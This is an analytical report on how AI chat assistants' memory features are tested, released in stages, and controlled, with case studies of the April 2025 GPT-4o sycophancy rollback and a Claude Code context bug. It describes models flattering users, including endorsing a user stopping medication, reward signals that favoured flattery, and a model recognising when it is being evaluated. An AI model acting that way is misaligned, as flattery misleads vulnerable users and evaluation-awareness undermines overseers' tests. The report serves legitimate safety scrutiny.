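OpenAI has since reported tests that do cross from one conversation to another. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) starts from the problem that a request can look harmless until someone reads it beside an earlier chat. Suppose a user writes on Monday that he can't forgive his former business partner and wants him to suffer. On Thursday he opens a new chat and asks what time offices in a certain building usually empty, which is an ordinary question unless the model knows about Monday's chat.

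OpenAI's solution is to have a model trained for safety reasoning write "safety summaries," short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context might be relevant, and how long to take it into account.

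In tests across several conversations, the rate of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, rose by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, but since no rate can exceed 100%, they must have been at most 66% for harm to others and 72% for suicide and self-harm. (If OpenAI meant percentage points, these limits are lower.) So before the change, the model must have failed at least a third of the hard cases of harm to others and more than a quarter of those about suicide and self-harm. In long single conversations, the rate of safe responses rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others.

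The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality over more than 4,000 evaluations. If the scale starts at 1, a factuality average of 4.34 could mean that most notes are slightly inaccurate, or that five in six are perfect and the sixth is completely wrong. A false note about suicidal intent could make ChatGPT treat a user warily for reasons the user can't guess. OpenAI also checked whether the notes made ordinary chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them.

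These tests do span multiple sessions, but OpenAI says that safety summaries aren't meant for general personalization or long-term memory, and it doesn't say whether ChatGPT's usual memory was on during the tests. The results show that a purpose-built note can make a later answer safer, but not what happens when the memory store also contains, for example, an entry saying that the user finds ChatGPT easier to talk to than his sister.

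The May work also leaves out emotional reliance, because it focuses on suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Yet dependence is the problem most likely to need a history of conversations to detect. OpenAI's example of a dependent user is someone who tells ChatGPT outright that he prefers talking to AI over real people. Many users who are growing dependent will never say that. They will ask about dinner, work and an argument with a friend every evening, and each chat will look fine by itself.

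### Bad scores and release decisions

OpenAI's addendum gives scores for the older and newer models but no pass mark. It also shows that the tests for emotional reliance and mental health didn't exist when the August version of GPT-5 came out. OpenAI ran them on that model afterwards, so the 27% result could not have delayed its release. The company then promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. That promise covers the GPT-6 generation, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, according to the Romanian news report *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). It doesn't commit OpenAI to holding back a model that fails the tests.

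In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with some regressions in how it responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic reported in the model's system card. It largely addressed them by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, and left improvements in training for future models. This may have been reasonable, because a system prompt can change behavior quickly. But the update applies only to Anthropic's own app, and businesses that build other products on the model write their own system prompts.

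Anthropic has mostly judged later Claude models "comparable" to their predecessors. It judged Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on wellbeing and other safeguards, though Opus 5's answers were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, calls that model's mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5. Such comparisons can miss a slow decline. If each new model can score one point lower than the last and still count as comparable, scores could fall five points over five releases without any release being flagged. A fixed minimum score would prevent this.

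The safeguards results summary in the Opus 5.5 card distinguishes single-turn tests, which use one message, from multi-turn tests, which use several, but mentions neither separate sessions nor a memory store. The equivalent summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, calls the results "mixed" compared with Mythos 5.

Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon states that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. This implies that a bad enough result could hold up a release. It is unclear from this wording whether any threshold concerns users in distress, and the risk chapters of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) begin with weapons and cyberattacks. The blogger also complains that Google compared Argon with whichever earlier Gemini model made it look better, most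 clearly on sycophancy.

According to the same review, Argon is much better than its predecessor at recognizing when it is being evaluated. This is a problem for all these tests, though the evidence on how much it affects Argon's behavior is mixed. Argon may easily recognize a scripted user in crisis as a test, particularly if that user has no chat history. Tests with months of ordinary chats in the memory store might be harder to recognize, as well as closer to what users experience.

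New models also come out before stored memories go out of date. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9, ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card. A day later, Google made a successor to Argon generally available (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). If a user keeps the same memory store through such an upgrade, the new model reads notes that the old one wrote. Anthropic's test with continued conversations comes closest to this situation, because the new model inherits an old model's mistakes.

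### Outside reviewers and regulators

Independent tests help check the companies' figures. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a suicide benchmark from the company Mpathic, for which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score for safety and helpfulness, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful responses. All the chatbots did worse on eating disorders, where users often describe the signs as dieting, discipline or fitness. One conversation may never contain enough evidence of an eating disorder, as with the user whose assistant recorded his very small meals as a taste for light food.

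Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with memory both on and off. Its reviewers used accounts representing teenagers aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. They concluded that Claude has "strong in-conversation safety features" and that it held firm when testers simulating a crisis pushed back or tried to change the subject.

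Switching memory on and off is the right way to isolate its effect, but a new account has nothing stored, so it will behave much the same either way. Reviewers would first have to build up a history in each account, preferably over weeks.

US authorities have asked about testing too. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry and ordered several companies to explain how they test companion chatbots before and after release. A company can comply with the order by describing whatever tests it already runs. That December, a group of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies asking them to test models for sycophantic and delusional answers before releasing them. The request carried the threat of state law, but it did not set a number of messages, sessions or weeks for the tests to cover.

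## Staged releases, default settings and incognito chats

Tests before launch miss some problems, so developers also try to limit how many people each one can reach. They release a memory feature to one group at a time, leave some features off until the user turns them on, and offer incognito or temporary chats that are not saved to memory.

The table below lists the main releases since February 2024. Most entries come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Anthropic's and Google's release notes for Claude and Gemini, and the companies' announcements. A few come from press reports: Particle.news' *Google's Gemini App Debuts Personal Context and Temporary Chat Modes* for Gemini's August 2025 release, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal* (2026) for ChatGPT's January 2026 update, 9to5Google (2026) for the February release to free Gemini users, and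 Android Authority for Gemini Live, the voice version. "Probably on" marks releases where OpenAI's wording implies that memory was on unless the user had turned it off.

| Date | Feature | Who received it | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 13, 2024 | ChatGPT: saved memories, trial | A small portion of free and Plus users | Probably on |
| Apr 29, 2024 | ChatGPT: saved memories | Plus users outside Europe and Korea | Probably on |
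| Sep 5, 2024 | ChatGPT: saved memories | Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users | Probably on |
| Feb 2025 | Gemini: recall of past chats | Paying subscribers | Worked on request |
| Apr 10, 2025 | ChatGPT: memory drawn from all past chats | Plus and Pro, with business and education plans to follow | Probably on, except for users who had opted out of memory |
| Jun 3, 2025 | ChatGPT: lighter version drawn from recent chats | Free users | Probably on |
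| Aug 11, 2025 | Claude: search of past chats | Max, Team and Enterprise | Worked on request |
| Aug 13, 2025 | Gemini: automatic memory of past chats | Users of the 2.5 Pro model in selected countries | On |
| Sep 11 and 18, 2025 | Claude: memory summary | Team, then Enterprise | Off |
| Oct 23, 2025 | Claude: memory summary | Max, then Pro over two weeks | Off |
| Jan 14, 2026 | Gemini: Personal Intelligence (beta) | US subscribers to AI Pro and Ultra | Off |
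| Jan 2026 | ChatGPT: better recall of past chats | Plus and Pro | Not stated |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini: automatic memory of past chats | Free users outside Europe | On (stated for Canada) |
| Mar 2, 2026 | Claude: memory summary | Free users | Not stated |
| Mar 2026 | Gemini: Personal Intelligence | Free users in the US | Off |
| After May 23, 2026 | Gemini Live: past chats and connected apps | Gemini Live users | On for people already using Personal Intelligence |
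| Jun 4, 2026 | ChatGPT: new system built on dreaming | Plus and Pro in the US, with other plans and countries to follow | On, with an option to return to saved memories |
| Jul 10, 2026 | Claude: separate entries replace the summary | Claude users (no plans named) | Not stated |
| Aug 25, 2026 | Claude: one memory for chat and Cowork, its tool for longer tasks | All plans | On for Free, Pro and Max; off for Team and Enterprise members |
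| Aug 27, 2026 | ChatGPT: temporary chats that can read memory | No plans named | Off |

These defaults appear current as of December 2026. OpenAI's notes up to October 30 and Anthropic's up to November 6 list no later changes to them. Google's notes up to the end of July have no entry for Personal Intelligence outside the US.

Companies have often released privacy controls more widely than memory itself. Every Claude user got incognito chats in September 2025, when only business customers were getting memory. PPC Land (2025) noted that Google offered temporary chats to all Gemini users while it limited personalization by model and country. In May 2026, OpenAI gave users on all consumer plans the list of sources under personalized answers, but kept the stronger personalization for paying subscribers. PPC Land took Google's release order as a sign that the company put privacy first. That may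 be right, but a chat without memory is also easier to release because it works much as the assistant did before.

### Why companies release memory in stages

Anthropic tied its release stages to safety most directly. In September 2025, it called its plan a "thoughtful phased approach", with more testing before a wider release.

OpenAI and Google wrote more about learning from users. The clearest result is the "Memory updated" notice that OpenAI added to ChatGPT after its 2024 trial. Users can open the list of memories from the notice and delete an entry. The woman in the laptop example could have used it on Monday evening to see that ChatGPT had saved "User plans to leave her job" and correct it. But the notice works best for entries that ChatGPT writes during a chat. Background synthesis can rewrite the memory store after she has closed the app, when there is no message on the screen to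 show a notice with.

Woodward likewise wrote that Google was "starting with this limited group to learn" when it released Personal Intelligence to US subscribers.

Limited computing power is another reason for releasing memory features in stages. In June 2025, free ChatGPT users got only a lighter version of chat-history memory, which offered what OpenAI called short-term continuity. A year later, OpenAI said it had cut the computing power needed to serve dreaming to free users by a factor of about five, which made a fuller version practical for them.

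Subscriptions also affect who gets a feature first. When OpenAI introduced the paid Plus plan in February 2023, it advertised early access to experimental features as a benefit. So paying users may come first because the company promised them early access, whether or not they make a good test group.

OpenAI left Europe and Korea out of its April 2024 release, and Google left Europe out in February 2026. Neither company gave a reason. Regulatory review is a likely explanation, since EU data protection law (the GDPR) has special rules for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. OpenAI has often delayed other personal features in Europe. Custom instructions, which let users tell ChatGPT about themselves, reached free users in the EU and UK in August 2023, 12 days after free users elsewhere. In August 2026, Computer History, which lets ChatGPT refer to a user's activity on a Mac,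 reached Europe a week after its first release. Such short delays leave little time for new behavioral tests, so legal checks seem the better explanation. European users may still benefit from a delay if the company fixes problems that users elsewhere find first.

A company's reason for releasing a feature in stages determines when the next stage begins. A company waiting for safety results should move on only when it has them, but one waiting for a cheaper system or legal approval can move on without anyone having checked how memory changed the answers the first users received.

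### What the first users can reveal

Anthropic designed the memory feature for office users and released it to them first. Claude kept a separate memory for each project so that details about one client wouldn't appear in work for another, which Anthropic called a safety guardrail. Office users are well placed to notice if a confidential price turns up in the wrong proposal or if Claude keeps using last month's deadline, and their colleagues may catch what they miss.

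An early release to office users is much less likely to reveal whether memory makes lonely people more dependent on an assistant. Suppose that memory causes a harmful change for one in 20 people who use an assistant mainly for emotional support, and for nobody else. If 2% of office users and 20% of free users belong to that group, the harm affects one in 1,000 office users but one in 100 free users. Even an accurate measurement among office users would underestimate the rate among free users by a factor of ten. These figures are invented, but a similar error can occur whenever the first group uses the product differently from the next.

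Paying subscribers are closer to the general public. They may be better than free users for finding slow effects, because they probably use the assistant more and build up longer histories. But free users often get a different product. In 2025 they had the lighter memory, and since October 2026 the default chat model has been GPT-6 Luna on free plans and GPT-6 Sol on most paid ones. A good result among subscribers therefore comes from different people, often with a different memory feature and model than free users have.

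With Personal Intelligence, Google made nearly the opposite choice to Anthropic's. It excluded business and education accounts and offered the feature to individual subscribers, whose emails and family photos contain the kind of material that leads to the golf mistake. But it limited the release to paying subscribers in the US who had agreed to connect their apps.

OpenAI's 2024 trial included both free and paying users. If the company picked them at random, that small group represented other users better than a much larger group of volunteers would have.

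Anthropic waited about 18 weeks after the first individual subscribers got access before including free users, and OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to bring a lighter version of its 2025 system to free users. Both gaps are longer than the five weeks the laptop mistake took to develop, so slow effects had time to appear. Detecting them still required someone to measure them, and detecting rare ones also requires very large groups.

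Users don't always start with an empty memory store. When Claude's memory feature launched, it could build its first summary from a user's existing chats. Since March 2026, Google has let people bring memories into Gemini from other assistants by pasting in a summary the other assistant wrote or uploading their chat history. A trial can therefore include large memory stores from the start. But old chats written without memory can't show testers how an assistant's remembered mistakes influence the user, whose replies then go back into the store. Imported summaries also bring in errors made by another company's software, and Gemini's first memory users in 2025 had no import tool.

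### What opt-in changes

An opt-in feature lets people decide before the assistant uses their information in a new way. It also limits harm, because if only a tenth of eligible users turn the feature on, a serious fault affects only that tenth.

People who turn memory on differ from those who leave it off. They may trust the company more, worry less about privacy, or have a long project that they're tired of explaining. If they report that memory is useful, that is weak evidence that it would be useful to people who declined it. Comparing the assistant's answers to the two groups can also mislead. For example, people who opt in may already ask for more personal advice, and so receive more flattering answers with or without memory.

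A developer can solve part of this problem by sending invitations at random. Suppose it invites 100,000 users, leaves another 100,000 uninvited, and 20% of the invited users turn memory on. If the share of users who receive a clearly flattering answer is one percentage point higher in the whole invited group than in the uninvited group, memory must have raised that share by about five points among those who turned it on (1 ÷ 0.20 = 5). This assumes that the invitation alone has no effect and that uninvited users can't turn memory on. The result still applies only to the kind of person who accepts an invitation.

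Consent also depends on how clearly the company presents the choice. In Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*, Brady Snyder describes several pop-ups after the January 2026 launch that offered the options "Get Started" and "Not now". He decided to leave the feature off and thought he had, but then found that Gemini's memory of past chats was on by default, even for people who had pressed "Not now". That memory now had its own switch on the Personal Intelligence page. Google had kept its promise about connected apps, but Snyder, though careful, had misunderstood what he was declining.

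Permission for one use can also extend to others. According to Android Authority, Gemini Live could automatically draw on the memories of people who already used Personal Intelligence. In January, Google had been more careful with people who had connected their apps under an older system, keeping those connections working with limited features until the user chose the new version. That approach takes longer, but users have seen what they are agreeing to.

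### From optional to on by default

In October 2025, Anthropic told individual subscribers to enable memory in Settings. By August 2026, Anthropic was describing memory as on by default for Free, Pro and Max users. It stays off for members of Team and Enterprise plans until they turn it on, and their administrators decide whether it is available.

Gemini's change came earlier, in August 2025. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025) explains that subscribers previously had to ask Gemini to recall an old chat, while the new version could learn from past conversations without being asked. ChatGPT's memory was probably on from the beginning, but the setting came to cover more. A user who left it on in 2024 allowed ChatGPT to keep a list of notes. By 2026, ChatGPT could be continually updating its information about that user from her conversations.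 When OpenAI introduced the new use of past chats in April 2025, it did not by default include people who had already opted out of memory.

The best argument for turning memory on by default is that many people never open the settings menu. If a useful feature is off by default, it will mostly help people who are confident with technology, while someone who struggles to keep explaining a complicated situation may never find it. Google cited relevance as its reason for extending past-chat memory to everyone in Canada. Turning memory on by default also helps with testing, since a developer can randomly leave it off for some users and compare them with a much broader group than volunteers.

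OpenAI has also cited users' existing choices to justify a default. In September 2026, it changed the default permission for new connections to Health, the part of ChatGPT that can read medical records and fitness data. Unless users change their settings, ChatGPT can now use the connected data when it is relevant without asking each time. OpenAI said that more than 70% of Health users already allowed this. The new default saves those who want it some trouble, but up to 30% of users had chosen differently, and new users like them now have to find the setting.

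The best argument against turning memory on by default is that users are less likely to notice when it's on and they don't want it than when it's off and they do. A user who has to repeat herself because memory is off may get annoyed enough to look for a solution. But when unwanted memory affects an answer, the answer still looks normal. For example, a woman buying a laptop doesn't know that a remembered sentence about her job has affected the recommendation, so she has no reason to check a setting.

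Turning memory off can also mean losing other features. Claude's monthly recap, which shows users how they spend their time with Claude, requires memory, as does Computer History in ChatGPT. Google's Daily Brief, a morning summary of a user's priorities, runs on Personal Intelligence. Each connection makes sense technically, but together they make memory harder to refuse.

Asking every user once whether to turn memory on, with neither answer already selected, seems better than turning it on silently. Answering would take a few seconds. Many people would press whichever button closed the box, so their consent would often be shallow, but they would at least have seen that the feature exists. Anthropic's rule for offices strengthens the case, because it lets employees decide before memory starts, while people using Claude alone at home don't get that choice. The difference is odd because, although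 companies have good reasons to protect their clients' information, the wellbeing risks are probably greater in private chats, where people talk about their health and families.

### What incognito chats and deletion leave behind

An incognito chat works well for a problem the user can foresee. Someone who wants to discuss a friend's illness can open one, and the assistant won't use, change or add to its memories of the user during the conversation. In ChatGPT, temporary chats also stay out of the visible history, and OpenAI said in 2024 that it wouldn't use them for training.

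The company may still keep a copy of an incognito chat for a while. Particle.news reported that Google deletes Gemini's temporary chats after 72 hours. Anthropic says the usual retention settings apply to incognito chats on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, so an employer's rules can determine how long a record lasts. These copies matter for privacy, but they won't change the assistant's answers if it can't use them in later chats.

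ChatGPT's temporary chats changed in August 2026. A user can now choose at the start to let one use her memories, custom instructions and connected tools, although it still won't create new memories. Otherwise, the chat uses none of them. She can also save a temporary chat, which turns it into a regular one that ChatGPT may refer to later.

With the new option, the laptop buyer could ask her question in two temporary chats, one with personalization and one without, and compare the recommendations without adding anything to her memory store. She would have to repeat this a few times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. A difference could also come from her custom instructions or connected tools. Gemini allows a more direct comparison, because users can regenerate an answer without personalization. 9to5Google also described a switch that turns Personal Intelligence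 off for a single prompt.

Almost nobody would repeat a question in an incognito chat if the first answer seemed sensible. People open incognito chats because a topic is private or because they want a fresh start, and a question about a laptop doesn't feel private. Incognito chats help users who already suspect that memory is the problem, but behavioral side effects often occur when users have no reason to suspect it.

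Incognito chats also don't remove information that is already in memory. To remove it, the user has to know where it is stored, because ChatGPT keeps saved memories even after the user deletes the chat they came from. On June 12, 2026, eight days after it began releasing the new system, OpenAI added a control called "Delete and turn off memory". It deletes the memories shown in the summary but not the old chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats if the user turns memory back on.

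In the laptop story, the user might delete the false entry about her job. But in another chat, she has already replied "True, I should be careful with money right now" to advice based on that entry. If she leaves that chat in her history, a later synthesis could draw on it and record that her finances are uncertain. To remove the mistake completely, she would have to find every conversation it influenced, including some that never mention her job. Deletion also can't reverse a purchase or undo any training a company has already done on the conversation.

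Other controls cover only part of what the assistant knows. The Decoder noted that ChatGPT has separate switches for saved memories and chat history, so turning off one can leave the other running. The memory summary also has a "Don't mention this again" option. Judging by its name, this option controls what ChatGPT mentions, and a fact can still affect a model's recommendation without being mentioned.

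Separate memories for projects can prevent some problems without the user having to delete anything. ChatGPT's project-only setting keeps outside memories out of a project and keeps the project's information out of other chats. If the woman had written her email to the manager in such a project, the remark about quitting couldn't have reached the laptop chat through memory, but she would have had to create the project before she knew the remark would matter. Since August 2026, users have been able to change this setting after creating a project, though OpenAI says the change can take a few hours.

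### Claude's limit on sensitive topics

By default, Claude doesn't store information about health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity or similar subjects, so the user doesn't have to choose a particular kind of chat to keep them out of memory. If the user turns on "Include sensitive topics in memory", Claude stores such information only from what the user says after that, and it displays a notice each time.

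Even when the setting is on, Claude does not save information that Anthropic excludes from memory: government identification numbers, criminal history, immigration status and anything that breaks the company's usage policy. Claude tells the user when it can't save something for this reason.

The setting limits what Claude stores. A user can still discuss her health in a chat, and Claude can use what she says for the rest of that conversation. Chat search is a separate function. Like OpenAI's rule about health details, the setting can exclude useful information. Claude doesn't store a gluten allergy, which is Anthropic's own example of something worth remembering, until the user changes the setting.

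Some facts are sensitive only by implication, which makes them hard to classify. "User eats halal food" looks like a food preference but suggests a religion. "User is busy every Thursday at four" is harmless unless that is when she sees her therapist. A strict filter would remove many useful entries of this kind, while a loose one would keep facts from which a model can easily infer the sensitive information.

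The donated ChatGPT histories give a rough idea of how much such a rule would leave in place. Dash and colleagues found that 7% of entries contained what the GDPR calls special-category data, which includes health, religion and politics, and 52% contained psychological information. Even if every special-category entry was also psychological, a rule that blocked only the legal categories would leave psychological information in at least 45% of entries. Claude's filter may be broader than the legal list, since it also covers "other similar areas", and Claude may not save the same things as ChatGPT. Still, a filter for health, religion and politics would probably let through the entry about quitting a job and a note that a user finds the assistant easier to talk to than his sister.

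### How people use these controls

There is little public evidence about how people use memory settings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can count how many users turn memory off or open an incognito chat, but their release notes don't include these figures. Snyder's experience is only one case, but it shows that someone who writes about these products for a living can misread the pop-ups.

The best outside evidence comes from a study by Dash and colleagues. The researchers recruited ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each participant had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Participants requested their data from OpenAI, as the GDPR allows, and donated their histories. The researchers analyzed 80 of these and found memory entries in 65.

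The researchers identified entries by finding records of the internal tool that ChatGPT uses to save memories, then traced each record back to the user message before it. The entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages. Within those conversations, ChatGPT updated its memory after about one message in eleven. People who had any entries had roughly 32 each on average.

The keyword search found only 84 explicit requests, from 25 people. The other 40 people with entries made no visible request. Some may have liked what ChatGPT saved, and some may have edited the list in Settings, which a search of messages would miss.

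The histories also provide better evidence on OpenAI's rule about health than the broader psychological category does. About 35% of participants had health information in their memories. By the study's percentages, there were nearly 90 such entries, slightly more than the total number of explicit requests to remember something on any subject. So unless almost every request in the sample was about health, ChatGPT saved much of this information without being asked, despite OpenAI's stated aim of steering it away from that. The count is approximate because GPT-4o labeled the entries, and it agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on average in a sample of 100.

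These 80 people are not typical of all ChatGPT users. Almost three quarters were men, two thirds were under 35, and nearly all lived in the US or Europe. They were willing to hand their chat histories to researchers, which suggests that they worry less about privacy than most people and may use temporary chats less often. The study didn't measure how often they used temporary chats or deleted memories. Fifteen of the 80 had no memory entries, which could mean that they had turned memory off or that their chats contained nothing ChatGPT was likely to save.

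## Two failures that passed pre-release tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an account of a change that passed the company's reviews but caused problems after release. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, made it flatter people. In March 2026, a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, made Claude lose track of its own reasoning. Memory was one factor in the first failure, and the second didn't involve a memory store. But both accounts describe what reviewers checked and missed in far more detail than the memory announcements do.

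### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness several times in its first year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers often test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model, and then evaluate that model for launch. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The memory change may have been narrow, since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for April 25 describe it only as "optimizing when it saves memories".

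In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's feedback change added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up simply because it agrees with them.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer ten points below an honest one, and each of three new signals scores it four points above. With any one of the new signals, the honest answer still wins by six points. With all three, the flattering answer wins by two. (The real case was messier, since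 fresher data isn't a reward signal.)

The combined model went through four kinds of review. Offline evaluations covered math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. In spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced model designers used the model and judged how it felt. Safety evaluations mainly tested whether a malicious user could get dangerous help, but also how the model handled questions about topics such as suicide. A small A/B test compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

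The safety evaluations could block a launch, but OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy.

The A/B test was a poor substitute because it counted some of the same reactions that training had rewarded. If a model learns to get thumbs-ups by flattering people, an A/B test that counts thumbs-ups will make the flattery look like an improvement.

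*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives more detail. Engineers had built many candidate versions, and the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores went into A/B testing. The winner was known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT the next day. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

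Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but the employees' version makes the decision to launch harder to excuse.

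OpenAI trusted the A/B test over the testers and later called this "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog entry named after OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake of the episode.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update had improved "both intelligence and personality", but The Decoder reported that he also admitted the model "glazes too much" (flatters people). Users complained right away. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other answers were dangerous, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes a report that ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

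OpenAI watched the feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it had seen that "in some cases, user memory contributes to exacerbating the effects of sycophancy", but added that "we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it". It doesn't say how many cases it examined or what it compared them with. It also doesn't say whether "user memory" means saved memories, the use of all past chats (added to ChatGPT two weeks earlier), or both. So the episode is weak evidence that memory causes flattery. It is also weak evidence that memory is harmless, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and would have had trouble detecting a broad increase.

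### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". The table below lists the main promises from that post and the longer one of May 2.

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | OpenAI published results for GPT-5 |
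| Let behavior problems block a launch | GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests before internal use |
| Run an opt-in "alpha" test with users in some cases | The release notes up to August 2026 mention none |
| Give more weight to spot checks and long-term satisfaction | Outsiders can't check this |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | OpenAI measured sycophancy in live use and added wellbeing tests |
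| Announce changes and their known limitations | OpenAI announced many changes but listed limitations for only some |
| Offer several default personalities | Users can now choose one |

The best evidence that OpenAI followed through is in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages likely to elicit flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model 0.052, where lower is better. This gain may be inflated, as in OpenAI's wellbeing tests, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. The early A/B tests with live users are more convincing. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. But OpenAI measured a random sample of responses, so the results can't show whether the same person received more flattery after two months than on the first day.

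Eight days before the system card came out, the Georgetown brief criticized OpenAI for publishing only high-level summaries of its fixes and not arranging independent verification of them. The card gives figures, but they still come from OpenAI.

OpenAI also kept its later promise to test for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies. It reports in the GPT-5.1 system card that its baseline safety review before release now includes tests for both.

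It is harder to tell whether a flattering personality would now stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking alignment evaluations" and a period of restricted use before more employees could use the model as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these measures out of concern that a model with dangerous hacking skills might act outside its permissions. They show that OpenAI is willing to hold back a model because of its behavior, but not that it would do so because of flattery.

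OpenAI has listed known limitations in some update announcements but not others. In June 2025, it listed several for a voice update, such as occasional drops in audio quality. When it announced four updates to its Instant chat models between February and May 2026, it described improvements in tone or style but listed no known limitations.

The incentive that favored HH also remained. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT sent employees an urgent message about competition, linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says return visits show that people find ChatGPT useful. That's often true, but HH also did well on that measure.

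A quick fix through the system prompt, like the one OpenAI made that Sunday night, can also overcorrect. *FIGS* (2026), a test of eight recent models, included a system prompt that told them to prioritize accuracy. The prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on sycophancy from 27.4% to 3.1%, but raised its failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5% in cases where some validation was appropriate. Across the models, 94% of the sycophancy failures that graders cited came after the first reply.

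### The Claude Code fault of March 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces about a month of complaints to three separate changes. One of them, released on March 26 and fixed on April 10, affected what Claude retained during a session.

When Claude works on a programming task, it reasons in text before it acts. The software normally sends this reasoning back to the model with each later request so that Claude can see why it made earlier edits. To save time and money, Anthropic's servers keep recently processed text in a temporary store called a cache. If a session sits idle long enough, the servers drop its text from the cache and have to process all of it again when the programmer returns.

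Anthropic wanted to make returning to an idle session cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, leaving less text to process, and then let new reasoning build up as usual. Because of a bug, it went on clearing reasoning on every later turn, so each request kept only the most recent block.

A programmer might, for example, come back from lunch and ask Claude to repair a payment form. Claude works out that it mustn't rename a certain field because another program depends on it. A few steps later, the session still contains the edits but not the reason for leaving the field alone. Claude might then rename the field or spend time working out the same thing again. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the fault also made some people reach their usage limits sooner, because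 the servers could reuse less cached text.

This was a loss of context within one session, not a failure of Claude's memory of the user. The bug didn't add or remove stored memories, and a new session worked normally until it had also been idle for an hour.

The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews. It also passed unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and end-to-end tests, which run the whole program. A test that finishes in a few minutes never reaches the idle limit. Even a test that resumed an old session could have passed if it checked only the first reply, because clearing the old reasoning at that point was correct. The error appeared only after Claude had produced more than one new block of reasoning. Testers can find it without waiting an hour by changing the program's clock, but they have to think of doing so and then keep the session going.

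Anthropic's employees also use Claude Code and take breaks from it, but many were using a version for testing new features instead of the public one. An internal experiment with message queues also made the fault harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning hid the fault in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when it tested public versions.

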